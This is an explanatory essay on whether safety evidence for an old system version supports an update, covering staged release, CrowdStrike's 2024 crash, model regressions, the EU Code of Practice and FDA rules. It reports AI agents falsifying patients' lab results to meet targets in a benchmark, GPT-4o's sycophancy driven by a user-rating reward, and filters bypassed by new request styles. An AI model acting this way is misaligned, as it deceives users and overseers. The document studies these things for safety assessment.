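The rule assumes the least favorable value of y, the chance that a faulty system would have survived its operation so far, because the true value is unknown. If the の probability that the system has no faults is P = 0.92, and the next stage is k = 5 times as long as the operation so far, that value is about 0.7, and confidence that the next stage will be safe is about 95%. Confidence is lowest at this middle value because a much worse system would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably survive the next stage too. An assessor who wants 95% confidence can therefore permit five times as much operation as the system has already completed safely, then recalculate as experience accumulates. The chance of an accident across all the stages is at most 8%, because only a system with faults can have one.

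With k = 5, one year of safe operation supports five more if the fleet stays the same size. A growing fleet uses up this allowance sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the permitted period is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period so far, or about 17 months after one safe year.

A sudden expansion uses the allowance faster still. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run safely for two years. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, or ten more years for the same five vehicles. But if the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the permitted period above 15 months.

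The rule applies only if accidents are independent and equally likely on every demand, and if early demands resemble later ones, so a summer trial is weak evidence about winter. The system must also have had no accidents so far, because a single one would prove that it has a fault. The assessor also needs substantial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, which may be reasonable for a simple vehicle in a mine but not for a car on public roads. For such cars, Bishop and colleagues suggest applying the rule only to early trials, which are short enough that a very low accident rate has almost the same effect as a rate of zero.

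The hardest condition for an update to meet is that the system must not change. Bishop and colleagues would let developers count the old version's safe operation if developers can convincingly show that the change did not reduce safety, but they leave open how to combine the two methods when this is uncertain. Staged release is meant to limit the harm if the claim of improvement is false. A developer who uses the old version's record to justify larger stages for the new version is relying on that same claim, so it is safer to restart the count with the new version's own operation.

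The main benefit of staging an update is that fewer vehicles have the faulty version while the developers notice the problem and respond. Staging may not change how much driving it takes for a fault to cause its first accident. Suppose that a fault causes one accident per million kilometres, each car drives 500 kilometres a day, and the response takes a week. A fleet of 100 cars would average about 0.35 further accidents in that week, and a fleet of 10,000 would average about 35.

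### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world without releasing it in stages. The update was a configuration file that specified which suspicious activity the company's security software should look for. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

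CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in software that the company had introduced in February. One type of detection rule had 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 inputs. Nobody noticed, because every earlier rule of this type, and all 12 automated test cases, accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value in that field. The program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

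The company also had an automatic validator that checked each file before release. The validator used the same mistaken definition, which specified that the program would supply 21 inputs, so it was not an independent check and let this file through.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the company's reasons for releasing the new rules: the tests in March, trust in the validator, and the success of earlier rules of the same type. The last reason relies on an old version's record. Four earlier releases had worked in service, but none of them used the 21st field, so they provided no evidence about it. Ariane 4's flights provided no evidence about Ariane 5 for the same reason.

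CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, starting with its own computers and then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It used neither safeguard for configuration files, which are data and not code. Being data did not make these files safer, because the new data caused the program to do something it had never done before.

A staged release would have worked well against this fault, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since added test groups of increasing size, with a waiting period before each expansion.

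Withdrawing an update can stop further harm quickly, but recovery may take much longer. In July 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received the file, but did not repair those that kept crashing and restarting. Ten days later, about 99% of the company's Windows installations were online again.

### Monitoring named assumptions

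After release, developers can compare the assumptions in a safety case with what happens in service. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits that show whether a particular claim still holds. Accident counts are "lagging" indicators because they measure harm that has already happened. "Leading" indicators, such as near misses, may give a warning sooner. For the braking monitor, the developers might choose these:

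| Assumption | Indicator | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers supervise as closely as before | Share of time they look away from the road | Leading |
| The monitor brakes only when a collision is near | Hard braking with nothing ahead | Leading |
| Traffic behind can stop in time | Collisions from behind after the monitor brakes | Lagging |
| B drives in the same conditions as A | Speeds, weather and types of road | Leading |

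For the first indicator, the stress test above suggests that the developers should act before drivers catch fewer than 75% of the obstacles left to them. Measuring that rate directly would be slow, because it takes about 30 such obstacles to tell a rate of 70% from 90% with reasonable confidence. At two per million kilometres, the cars would have to drive 15 million kilometres. A cabin camera can measure within days how often drivers look away, but the developers then have to show that looking away predicts missed obstacles. Bishop and colleagues call the link between such indicators and real safety a major concern.

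*Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) proposes recording such limits in safety contracts. A contract states what a part of the system guarantees and under what conditions. In an invented example, a safety case assumes that a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, but its main claim still holds at up to three failures. The contract records three as the limit. If service data later show five, engineers know that the assumption is false and can trace which claims depend on it. Without a contract, a maintenance team might replace the sensors without telling the people responsible for the safety case.

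To limit the harm from a false assumption, someone has to remain responsible for the safety argument after release. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, report that many carmakers still put the argument together at the end of development. They propose starting much earlier and continuing through operation, with monitoring to show when the argument needs an update.

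### When rollback makes things worse

If monitoring shows that an assumption is false, developers can often return to the old version, as Airbus did with the A320's software and as developers sometimes do with language models. But the old version may be less safe than it was if the world has changed while the new one was in use.

The braking monitor shows how rollback can increase harm. Suppose drivers have come to trust the monitor and now catch only six in ten of the obstacles left to them. With false alarms, B has 1.3 collisions per million kilometres, compared with A's original rate of one. Even so, going back to A would roughly triple the number of collisions until drivers regained their old habits, because A's computer misses ten obstacles per million kilometres and the drivers would hit four of them. The developers would do better to reduce the false alarms or improve supervision first.

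Rolling back an update that fixes a known fault brings the fault back. Developers therefore need to test the rollback before release and decide in advance which conditions would make it unsafe.

### Errors that appear too rarely or too late

Monitoring cannot quickly detect a small increase in a rare harm. The fleet of 100 cars in the RAND calculation drives about 22 million miles a year. At the death rate of human drivers, it would cause about one death every four years. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about one every two years, and detecting the difference by counting deaths alone could take decades.

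Most failures of protection systems are also invisible until an emergency. Suppose that a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year and that an update raises the shutdown system's probability of failure on demand from one in 10,000 to one in 100. On average, the operators would wait 100 years for the first failure to appear. Regular tests can reveal some of these faults earlier, but only if the tests include the conditions that cause them.

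Other errors appear too late for anyone to respond. On the first Ariane 5, the active navigation unit shut down 72 milliseconds after the standby unit, and no ground crew could have restored the old software in that time. Developers have to limit the harm from such errors before release, preferably in a way that does not depend on the doubtful assumption. On the 737 MAX, a firm limit on the total movement MCAS could command would have reduced the danger however slowly the pilots reacted.

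## Why retrained models weaken the claim

Retraining changes the original neural network, whereas engineers can add a braking monitor to a car without changing its original braking software. The network computes every answer from the same large set of learned numbers, called weights, and training adjusts many of them at once. A change meant to improve driving in rain can therefore alter driving on a dry road. The subset argument holds only if every failure of B is also a failure of A, and there is no reason to expect that after retraining.

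### New failures and removed failures

Let N be the share of cases that A handled correctly and B gets wrong, and R the share that A got wrong and B handles correctly. Cases that both get wrong count equally towards X_A and X_B, so they cancel:

X_B − X_A = N − R.

An average score shows only this difference. Suppose that a model's accuracy rises from 95% to 96% and that 2% of cases regress. The failure rate falls by one point, so R must be 3%. In 10,000 cases, the results are:

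| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| A wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Half of B's failures are new. The two accuracies alone are consistent with any regression rate from zero to 4%, and at 4% all of B's failures would be new.

B could still be more dangerous than A. Total harm rises if the 200 new failures are on average more than 1.5 times as harmful as the 300 removed. The number of failures can also rise for a customer with a different mix of cases. If the customer encounters the regressed cases twice as often and the repaired ones no more often, B adds 400 failures and removes 300.

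The safest way to set φ is to use the probability that the change added no new failures at all. Retraining nearly always adds some, so φ in that strict sense is close to zero. Developers can limit the claim to the most dangerous failures, since B may have added none of those, or claim only that B fails no more often than A overall in a stated mix of cases. Both claims need tests of B itself, so the argument relies less on A's record.

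### From image classifiers to language models

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called a regression a "negative flip" and measured the share of all test images that regressed. They compared two copies of one image classifier, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both copies were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would make 5.2% of the images regress, with no change in accuracy and no mistake that a reviewer could find. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one made about 3% of the images regress.

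Testers cannot find all regressions by looking only at cases where the old model was unsure. *ELODI* (2022) notes that regressions include high-confidence mistakes as well as borderline cases. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that when the margins between categories are small, a slight boundary shift can overturn even a confident, correct answer.

For language models, Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of successive models on six tests. Each model answered each question once, in a setting that always produces the same answer. Their rate is the share of A's correct answers that B loses, so it comes out higher than a share of all cases would. These are some of their results:

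| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | A's correct answers that B lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Short programs (MBPP) | +2.8 | 40 of 296 (13.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +35.6 | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |
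| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

The gain in accuracy poorly predicts how many previously correct answers an update will lose. Qwen3 gained two to three points on each of its three tests, but the share of previously correct answers it lost was eleven times as large on multiple choice as on school mathematics. Some of the old model's correct multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, since it was right only about 42% of the time and had to answer without showing any working.

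Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, reduced the role of luck by asking each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. In the same Qwen update, accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The new model was reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Sheng and Lu used a different method, and their counts convert to similar shares of all questions, 14.3% and 12.2%. For half of the questions that changed, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least nine, which is far too much to be luck.

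In one check, Cacioli swapped the version labels at random and found that chance could produce up to 299 deteriorations, more than the 254 he observed. This seems to be contrary evidence, but it provides little evidence about whether the answers changed. Swapping the labels turns a loss into a gain, so the check seems mainly to test whether gains outnumber losses.

Cacioli also studied the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The paper gives conflicting totals of changed questions for that pair (426 and 591), so the pattern of changes is more useful than the rates. The new Llama improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics. Qwen3 got worse at law, so a law firm that chose it for its higher average would have received a worse model for its own work.

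Testing each question only once can miss such changes. In the Llama pair, answers to 425 questions changed reliably between right and wrong over ten attempts, and single answers missed 179 of these changes. Of the 329 changes that single answers did show, 83 were not reliable. All the language models in these two studies are small, and none is newer than April 2025, so the rates may not apply to the largest current ones.

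### Regressions in safety behaviour

A model can become more accurate and also more likely to choose harmful actions, so developers have to measure safety behaviour separately. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicts with the rules. In one, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify, and the agent can edit the patients' laboratory results. Four AI models scored each run, and the researchers counted it as misaligned if the median score indicated a deliberate violation.

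Current models had a higher misalignment rate than their predecessors in four of nine product families and a lower rate in the other five. Grok's rate rose by 22.8 percentage points and GPT's by 14.9, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Since the rise equals new failures minus removed failures (N − R), at least 22.8% of Grok's runs and 14.9% of GPT's were new failures, and more if the update also removed some. In the five families that improved, the averages do not show how many new failures occurred.

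Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) found similarly mixed results in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They tested four older models, and later their successors, on 726 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Human raters judged that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers more often than their predecessors, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models did so less often. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused far fewer requests. Their developers may have intended this, but a deliberate change can still add failures.

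A decline in safety is not always permanent. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that safety fell in Google's Gemma 3 and recovered in Gemma 4. The researchers suspect that redesigning Gemma 3 to accept images made it less safe, though their two judges agreed only weakly on which answers were harmful.

There is also evidence of stability. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance vary less within a model family than between families, even over several generations. Unsafe output from Llama models stayed near zero from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 on a test about hateful content. This is a good reason to expect a successor to resemble its predecessor on average, but a weaker reason to expect it to be safe on the same prompts, because two models with equal failure rates can fail on different cases, as the two image classifiers did.

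### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score the model's answers during training, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Safety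 in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging separately trained parts carries the same danger, because the combination can invalidate the assumptions behind each part's tests.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

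The false assumption was that a serious fault in the model's behaviour would lower its test results. People often enjoy flattery, so this fault could raise the model's ratings. Users' approval was also part of the training signal, so the A/B test, like CrowdStrike's validator, was not an independent check. The test was in effect a small first stage of release, but releasing in stages cannot stop a fault that improves the results.

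By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new models early.

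A sycophancy test should help catch the same fault if it returns. OpenAI's promise to block a release over testers' doubts, even when the measurements look good, is more useful for faults that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI made these commitments a week after the release, so its account cannot show how well they worked.

### Training against regressions

Developers can train a model to reduce regressions, though nobody has shown how to eliminate them. Yan and colleagues penalised the new classifier for departing from the old one's output, most heavily where the old one had been right. In one experiment this cut regressions from 6.4% to 2.4% of pictures, while the overall error rate hardly changed.

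*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two later approaches. Some researchers set a maximum regression rate during training, and others keep the old model running and choose between its answer and the new one. Choosing the better answer is difficult. Sheng and Lu sent the old model the 10% of questions most likely to regress, and this clearly raised accuracy in only one of three examples, by 1.8 points. In the others, the old model's mistakes cancelled the benefit.

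A low regression rate on the training data is weak evidence of a low rate on other cases. Developers who still want to claim some improvement need further protection or evidence.

### Keeping an outer monitor unchanged

If the developers retrain only the model and leave a separate safety monitor unchanged, harm still requires both to fail. The chance of harm is the model's failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures that the monitor misses. Retraining can change that share even though the monitor is the same.

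Suppose that A's model fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor misses one failure in 100, so harm occurs once in 100,000 demands. The retrained model fails half as often, but its failures look more like normal behaviour, and the unchanged monitor misses one in ten. Harm now occurs five times in 100,000 demands, so the system is less safe even though the model fails less often.

The argument therefore assumes that the monitor catches B's failures as well as it caught A's, and that its safe action still works in the situations B creates. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, notes that an update can change both the situations a robot enters and the internal signals that some monitors read. Those monitors need to be recalibrated with data from the updated robot, which means that they change too. The survey also recommends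 recording the actions a robot proposes separately from those it carries out, because frequent corrections can hide a dangerous model.

A monitor that doesn't depend on the model is easier to rely on. For example, a mechanical limit on a robot arm's force holds for every version of the software. The limit supports a fixed safety bound for B as well as a comparison with A, but only for injuries that require more force than it allows.

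### Paired tests with a stated margin

In a paired test, developers run both versions on the same n cases and count the regressions and the repairs. They choose a margin beforehand, which is the largest increase in the failure rate they would accept. With N and R now standing for the shares in the test, a 95% upper limit on the increase is roughly

N − R + 1.645 · √[(N + R − (N − R)²) / n].

For the model whose accuracy rose from 95% (version A) to 96% (version B), a test of 1,000 cases would contain about 20 regressions and 30 repairs. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the increase in error rate is then +0.16 points, which satisfies a margin of 0.2 points but does not show that B is at least as good as A. With 2,000 cases in the same proportions, the limit falls to −0.18 points, which does show that. If the developers had tested each version on a different 1,000 cases, the limit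 would have been +0.52 points, because differences between the two sets would have added uncertainty.

As with other tests, the cases must be independent, realistic and correctly marked. The calculation also treats every failure as equally bad, but developers can avoid this by setting a separate, stricter margin for the most dangerous failures. If a model's answers vary, it needs several attempts at each question. Cacioli estimates that three are enough for fairly reliable scores per question.

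Ten updates that each raise the failure rate by 0.2 points can all stay within the allowed margin while raising the rate by two points in total. Developers can prevent this by also comparing each new version with one fixed older version.

Pairing helps much less with rare harms. Developers need about 300,000 cases without a regression to show with 95% confidence that regressions occur in fewer than one case in 100,000. They would need roughly as many cases to show the same failure rate for B alone.

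### Guarantees of policy improvement

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Zhou and colleagues describe statistical methods that accept a new policy only if the data give enough confidence that its performance meets a set threshold. If the threshold is the old policy's performance, these methods limit the chance of accepting a worse one. A related approach, the Seldonian framework, tests whether a policy stays within stated limits on behaviour and can end without returning a new policy when the evidence is too weak.

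Some of these methods evaluate the new policy from records of the old one, so nobody has to run the new policy first. They commonly reweight the records. If the old policy braked in a certain situation 10% of the time and the new one would brake 50% of the time, each recorded case of braking there counts five times. If the old policy never braked there, reweighting can't show what braking would do. The guarantee therefore assumes that the records cover everything the new policy might do. It also assumes that the world still responds as it did under the old policy. The guarantee applies to an average score, which rare disasters may hardly affect.

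To set φ, an assessor has to know not only the limit on false acceptance but also how often the developers' candidates are real improvements, so a 5% limit does not mean that φ is 95%. Suppose that developers produce 1,000 candidates, of which 900 are worse than the old policy and 100 are better. The method accepts 5% of the worse ones, which is 45, and half of the better ones, which is 50. Of the 95 accepted policies, 45 are worse than the one they replace, so φ is about 53%.

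### Choosing versions on the same test

Developers often try many versions and keep the one with the best test result, which overstates its accuracy. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 95%, the same as A, and each answers the same 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 96.3% on average. The developers would report a gain of 1.3 points when there was none. Candidates trained in similar ways share many errors, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it.

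A pass mark has the same problem. If each candidate that is no better than A has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 such candidates passes is about 64%. The developers could lower each candidate's chance to 0.25%, which keeps the total below 5%, but this works only if they fixed the list of candidates beforehand.

When each result influences the next version, the developers gradually fit their models to the questions, even if no model trains on them. This can happen even when the questions are hidden, because developers also learn from the scores. Zhou and colleagues therefore call for new evidence or a statistical correction designed for repeated use of the same questions. The simplest protection is to hold back a second set of questions and use it once, on the version the developers have already chosen. If that version fails and they revise it, they need a new set.

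### Carrying evidence across generations of robots

These problems become harder when a robot produces its own updates. Zhou and colleagues consider robots that revise both their software and the procedure for making and approving revisions. An error in the approval step could then affect every later generation. They propose an evaluator outside the robot, with tests and scoring rules that the robot cannot read or change. Permission to operate in the physical world would be a separate decision, because a higher score does not show that a robot is safe to release.

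Each generation would also keep records of its software version, the conditions it worked in, any human interventions and the outcomes. Engineers could then see which assumptions a later change affects. The survey suggests what they should check before reusing older evidence:

| What changed | Earlier evidence | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy adapted to new conditions | Measured safety violations in the tested conditions | Violations in both old and new conditions, including those during adaptation |
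| The robot moved to a new environment | Statistical limits on expected harm | Whether their assumptions cover the new environment |
| The robot's body or controls changed | Proof that the controller stays within a safe region | Sensors, motor limits and timing |
| The monitor or recovery system changed | Measured false-alarm rate | Missed hazards, delays and whether recovery is still possible |

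Zhou and colleagues estimate risk over many rounds by adding up the limits for each round. If δ_k is an upper limit on the chance of a physical safety violation in round k, the chance of at least one violation in K rounds is at most δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_K. Twenty rounds with a limit of 1% each could carry a total risk of up to 20%. The rounds don't have to be independent, but each limit must remain valid as the robot changes, and a limit calculated from an outdated model of the robot isn't valid. The total must also include harm from rejected updates, because the robot has to try them out before rejecting them.

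To keep the total risk below 1% over any number of rounds, developers could allow a 0.5% risk in the first round and halve the allowance each time. The tenth round could then carry a risk of only about 0.001%. Each round would need much stronger evidence than the last, and evidence from real robots accumulates slowly.

The table is the survey's own synthesis, and the survey warns that the underlying studies do not establish safety for arbitrary revisions of the improvement procedure. It also found no robot that yet meets its full definition of recursive self-improvement, so nobody has been able to test the proposals on one.

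Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, add that a mistake in scoring a robot's attempts can reinforce the faulty action, which the robot then carries out on real hardware. Restoring the old software does not repair a damaged object or a worn gripper. A robot running version A's software again may therefore no longer be the system that produced A's record.

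## When a new AI model or device may rely on the evidence for an old one

Regulators and AI developers have to decide how much of an old version's evidence to accept for a new one. Their rules differ in what the developer must show and who judges it:

| Rule | What the developer must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial equivalence (American medical devices) | The new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale | The FDA |
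| Predetermined change control plan (American medical devices) | Each change passes tests agreed in advance | The FDA approves the plan and the manufacturer applies it |
| "Similarly safe or safer" model (EU) | The new model poses no materially greater risk than a reference model | The developer, who must justify the decision to the EU's AI Office |
| AI companies' own safety policies | Usually, that the model is below a capability threshold or has adequate safeguards | The developer |

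### Substantial equivalence

Many medical devices reach the American market because the FDA accepts that they are substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. The manufacturer chooses a predicate that is legally on sale and has the same intended use as the new device. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

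This is close to an improvement claim, so it also relies on premise 1, that the old version was safe enough. But the predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an even older device. The oldest predicates went on sale before May 1976, when the current law took effect, and did not need the FDA's permission at the time.

Small losses can add up along a chain of comparisons, even if every comparison is accurate, just as they can with repeated updates to an AI model. If a heart monitor detects 95% of dangerous rhythms and each new model detects 98% as many as the one before, the tenth successor detects only about 78%. Long chains do occur in practice. The all-metal hip implant described earlier had 95 devices in its ancestry.

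For some well-understood devices, the FDA lets manufacturers avoid this drift by meeting set performance criteria instead of comparing the product directly with a predicate.

If a predicate later proves dangerous, the devices that relied on it do not automatically lose their permission to be sold. The FDA can act against each of them, but someone first has to find out which ones share the weakness.

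### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for makers of AI devices, who may want to retrain them often. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that a change control plan lets the FDA authorise future modifications as part of the original application. The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). They cover AI-enabled software in general, whereas the draft covered only machine learning (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

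A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits, including how the changes might affect one another. If a planned change passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. A significant change outside the plan still needs one.

The FDA therefore accepts an improvement argument before version B exists. In this case, φ is the share of changes passing the tests that turn out to be no less safe, so it describes the testing procedure rather than one particular change. The procedure's assumptions also matter more than those behind a single application. If the test images came from unusually healthy patients, for example, that mistake affects every update the manufacturer approves using them.

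The choice of pass mark can also hide regressions. Suppose that a program looks for fractures in X-ray images, and its plan allows retraining for a new type of scanner if the program still finds at least 90% of the fractures in a test set. The figures are invented:

| Scanner | Fractures in the test | Found before retraining | Found after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old type | 900 | 846 (94%) | 828 (92%) |
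| New type | 100 | 60 (60%) | 90 (90%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 906 (90.6%) | 918 (91.8%) |

The update passes and the total improves, but a hospital that has only the old scanner now misses 8% of fractures instead of 6%, a third more. A better plan would set a separate limit for each type of scanner.

Under American law, if a device has changed under a plan, only the version that the FDA originally authorised can serve as a predicate for another device. A competitor therefore can't base its application on a version that the FDA has never reviewed. The device itself can still drift through a series of approved updates, so the plan should also require each update to be compared with the original version.

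### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because these models could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter.

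That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, allows lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Developers apply the test separately to each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation or loss of human control. The old model, A, can be a safe reference model if:

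1. it went on the market before the Code's publication, or it completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report;
2. the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards;
3. there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

The new model, B, is similarly safe or safer if:

1. the developer has looked for new risks and does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for B to cause this kind of harm;
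2. B scores no higher than A on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error (the developer may also disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk);
3. no known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information about A.

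Under the second condition, a higher score disqualifies the model because these benchmarks measure what a model could help someone do. A higher score on a test of dangerous biology, for example, means more risk. The condition rules out most flagship models, which developers usually release because they are more capable, so the exemption is more likely to suit a smaller, cheaper model or a modest update. The condition doesn't make sense for tests of good behaviour, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, because a lower score on those means more danger.

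### What a developer no longer has to do

For a model that passes the test, the Code relaxes four duties:

- The developer need not have independent outside experts evaluate the model for that risk.
- After release, it need not give outside evaluators free access to study that risk.
- It need not publish a summary of its safety report on the model.
- It need not send the AI Office an updated report every six months, provided that the model passes the test for every identified risk.

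The developer must still identify risks, decide whether they are acceptable and maintain safeguards. It must also send the AI Office a report that justifies its use of the exemption.

All four exemptions reduce what outsiders can see, and outsiders are the most likely to notice that a developer's comparison is wrong. Samwald and colleagues justify the lighter duties by arguing that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that developers should not have to repeat assessments that remain valid. This is reasonable if B is a smaller copy of A, because skilled evaluators could spend the time on a more dangerous model. It is less convincing if B has changed in ways that A's evaluation did not cover.

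### Equal scores with different safeguards

Suppose AI models A and B have equal knowledge of biology and get the same scores on every biology benchmark. Both have a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, but B's developers replaced the old filter because it also blocked many legitimate questions. In their tests, the old filter let through 1% of dangerous requests and the new one let through 3%.

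B passes the second condition, because the benchmarks measure the model's knowledge and not the filter. It may also pass the first, since the route to harm is unchanged. It fails the third, because the developers know about a difference that triples the number of dangerous requests getting through. The third condition is essential because B would have qualified on benchmark scores alone.

Suppose the new filter lets through only 1% of requests in the developers' tests, but those tests use requests that people wrote to defeat the old filter. The developers don't know that a new style of request gets past the new filter 10% of the time, so they might honestly conclude that B meets all three conditions. Independent evaluators might have tried the new style, but the exemption means the developers don't have to involve any.

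The Code reduces this danger by requiring developers to use the best available methods to test their safeguards against determined attackers. A developer who never tried new attacks would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. But this protection depends on how well the developer tests its own filter, and an outside evaluator would have checked that testing.

### If the reference model proves unsafe

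If A later loses its status as a safe reference model, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments that B skipped. This is stricter than the American rule for devices, under which nothing happens automatically when a predicate fails. Six months can still be long compared with the time between model releases. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

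Developers may not use the six months to keep selling a model they know to be dangerous. Under a separate rule, they may continue only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards or restrict or withdraw the model. They must also update the safety report within a reasonable time if they have reason to think its main justification no longer holds. If a deliberate change triggers such an update, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

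The Code can be read as either allowing or forbidding B to serve as the reference for a third model, C. A reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, and B skipped parts of it. But a developer could argue that B completed every part that applied to it. The stricter reading is safer because it prevents a chain in which each model is slightly riskier than the last. The exception for models that predate the Code creates a problem similar to the one with devices from before 1976, because in both cases the reference may never have had a full assessment. The exception should matter less as developers retire the older models.

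According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for these models were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Code's record is therefore too short to show how often developers misjudge such comparisons.

### When AI companies reassess their own models

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early company policies typically required evaluations during training and before and after deployment. How much testing a new model needs often depends on a measure of its capability.

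Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements from further training and similar techniques. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, so a full assessment was not required, but it ran some tests voluntarily.

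Under a policy it has since replaced, Anthropic compared each new model with the last one to have had a full assessment, so that small increases in capability could not add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment. Suppose that each of three successive models increases effective compute by 60%. None has four times the effective compute of its immediate predecessor, but the third has 1.6³, or about 4.1, times that of the last assessed model, which triggers the assessment.

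According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, Google DeepMind's policy in 2025 required company councils to review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could create new routes and also needs safeguards during development. The company applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

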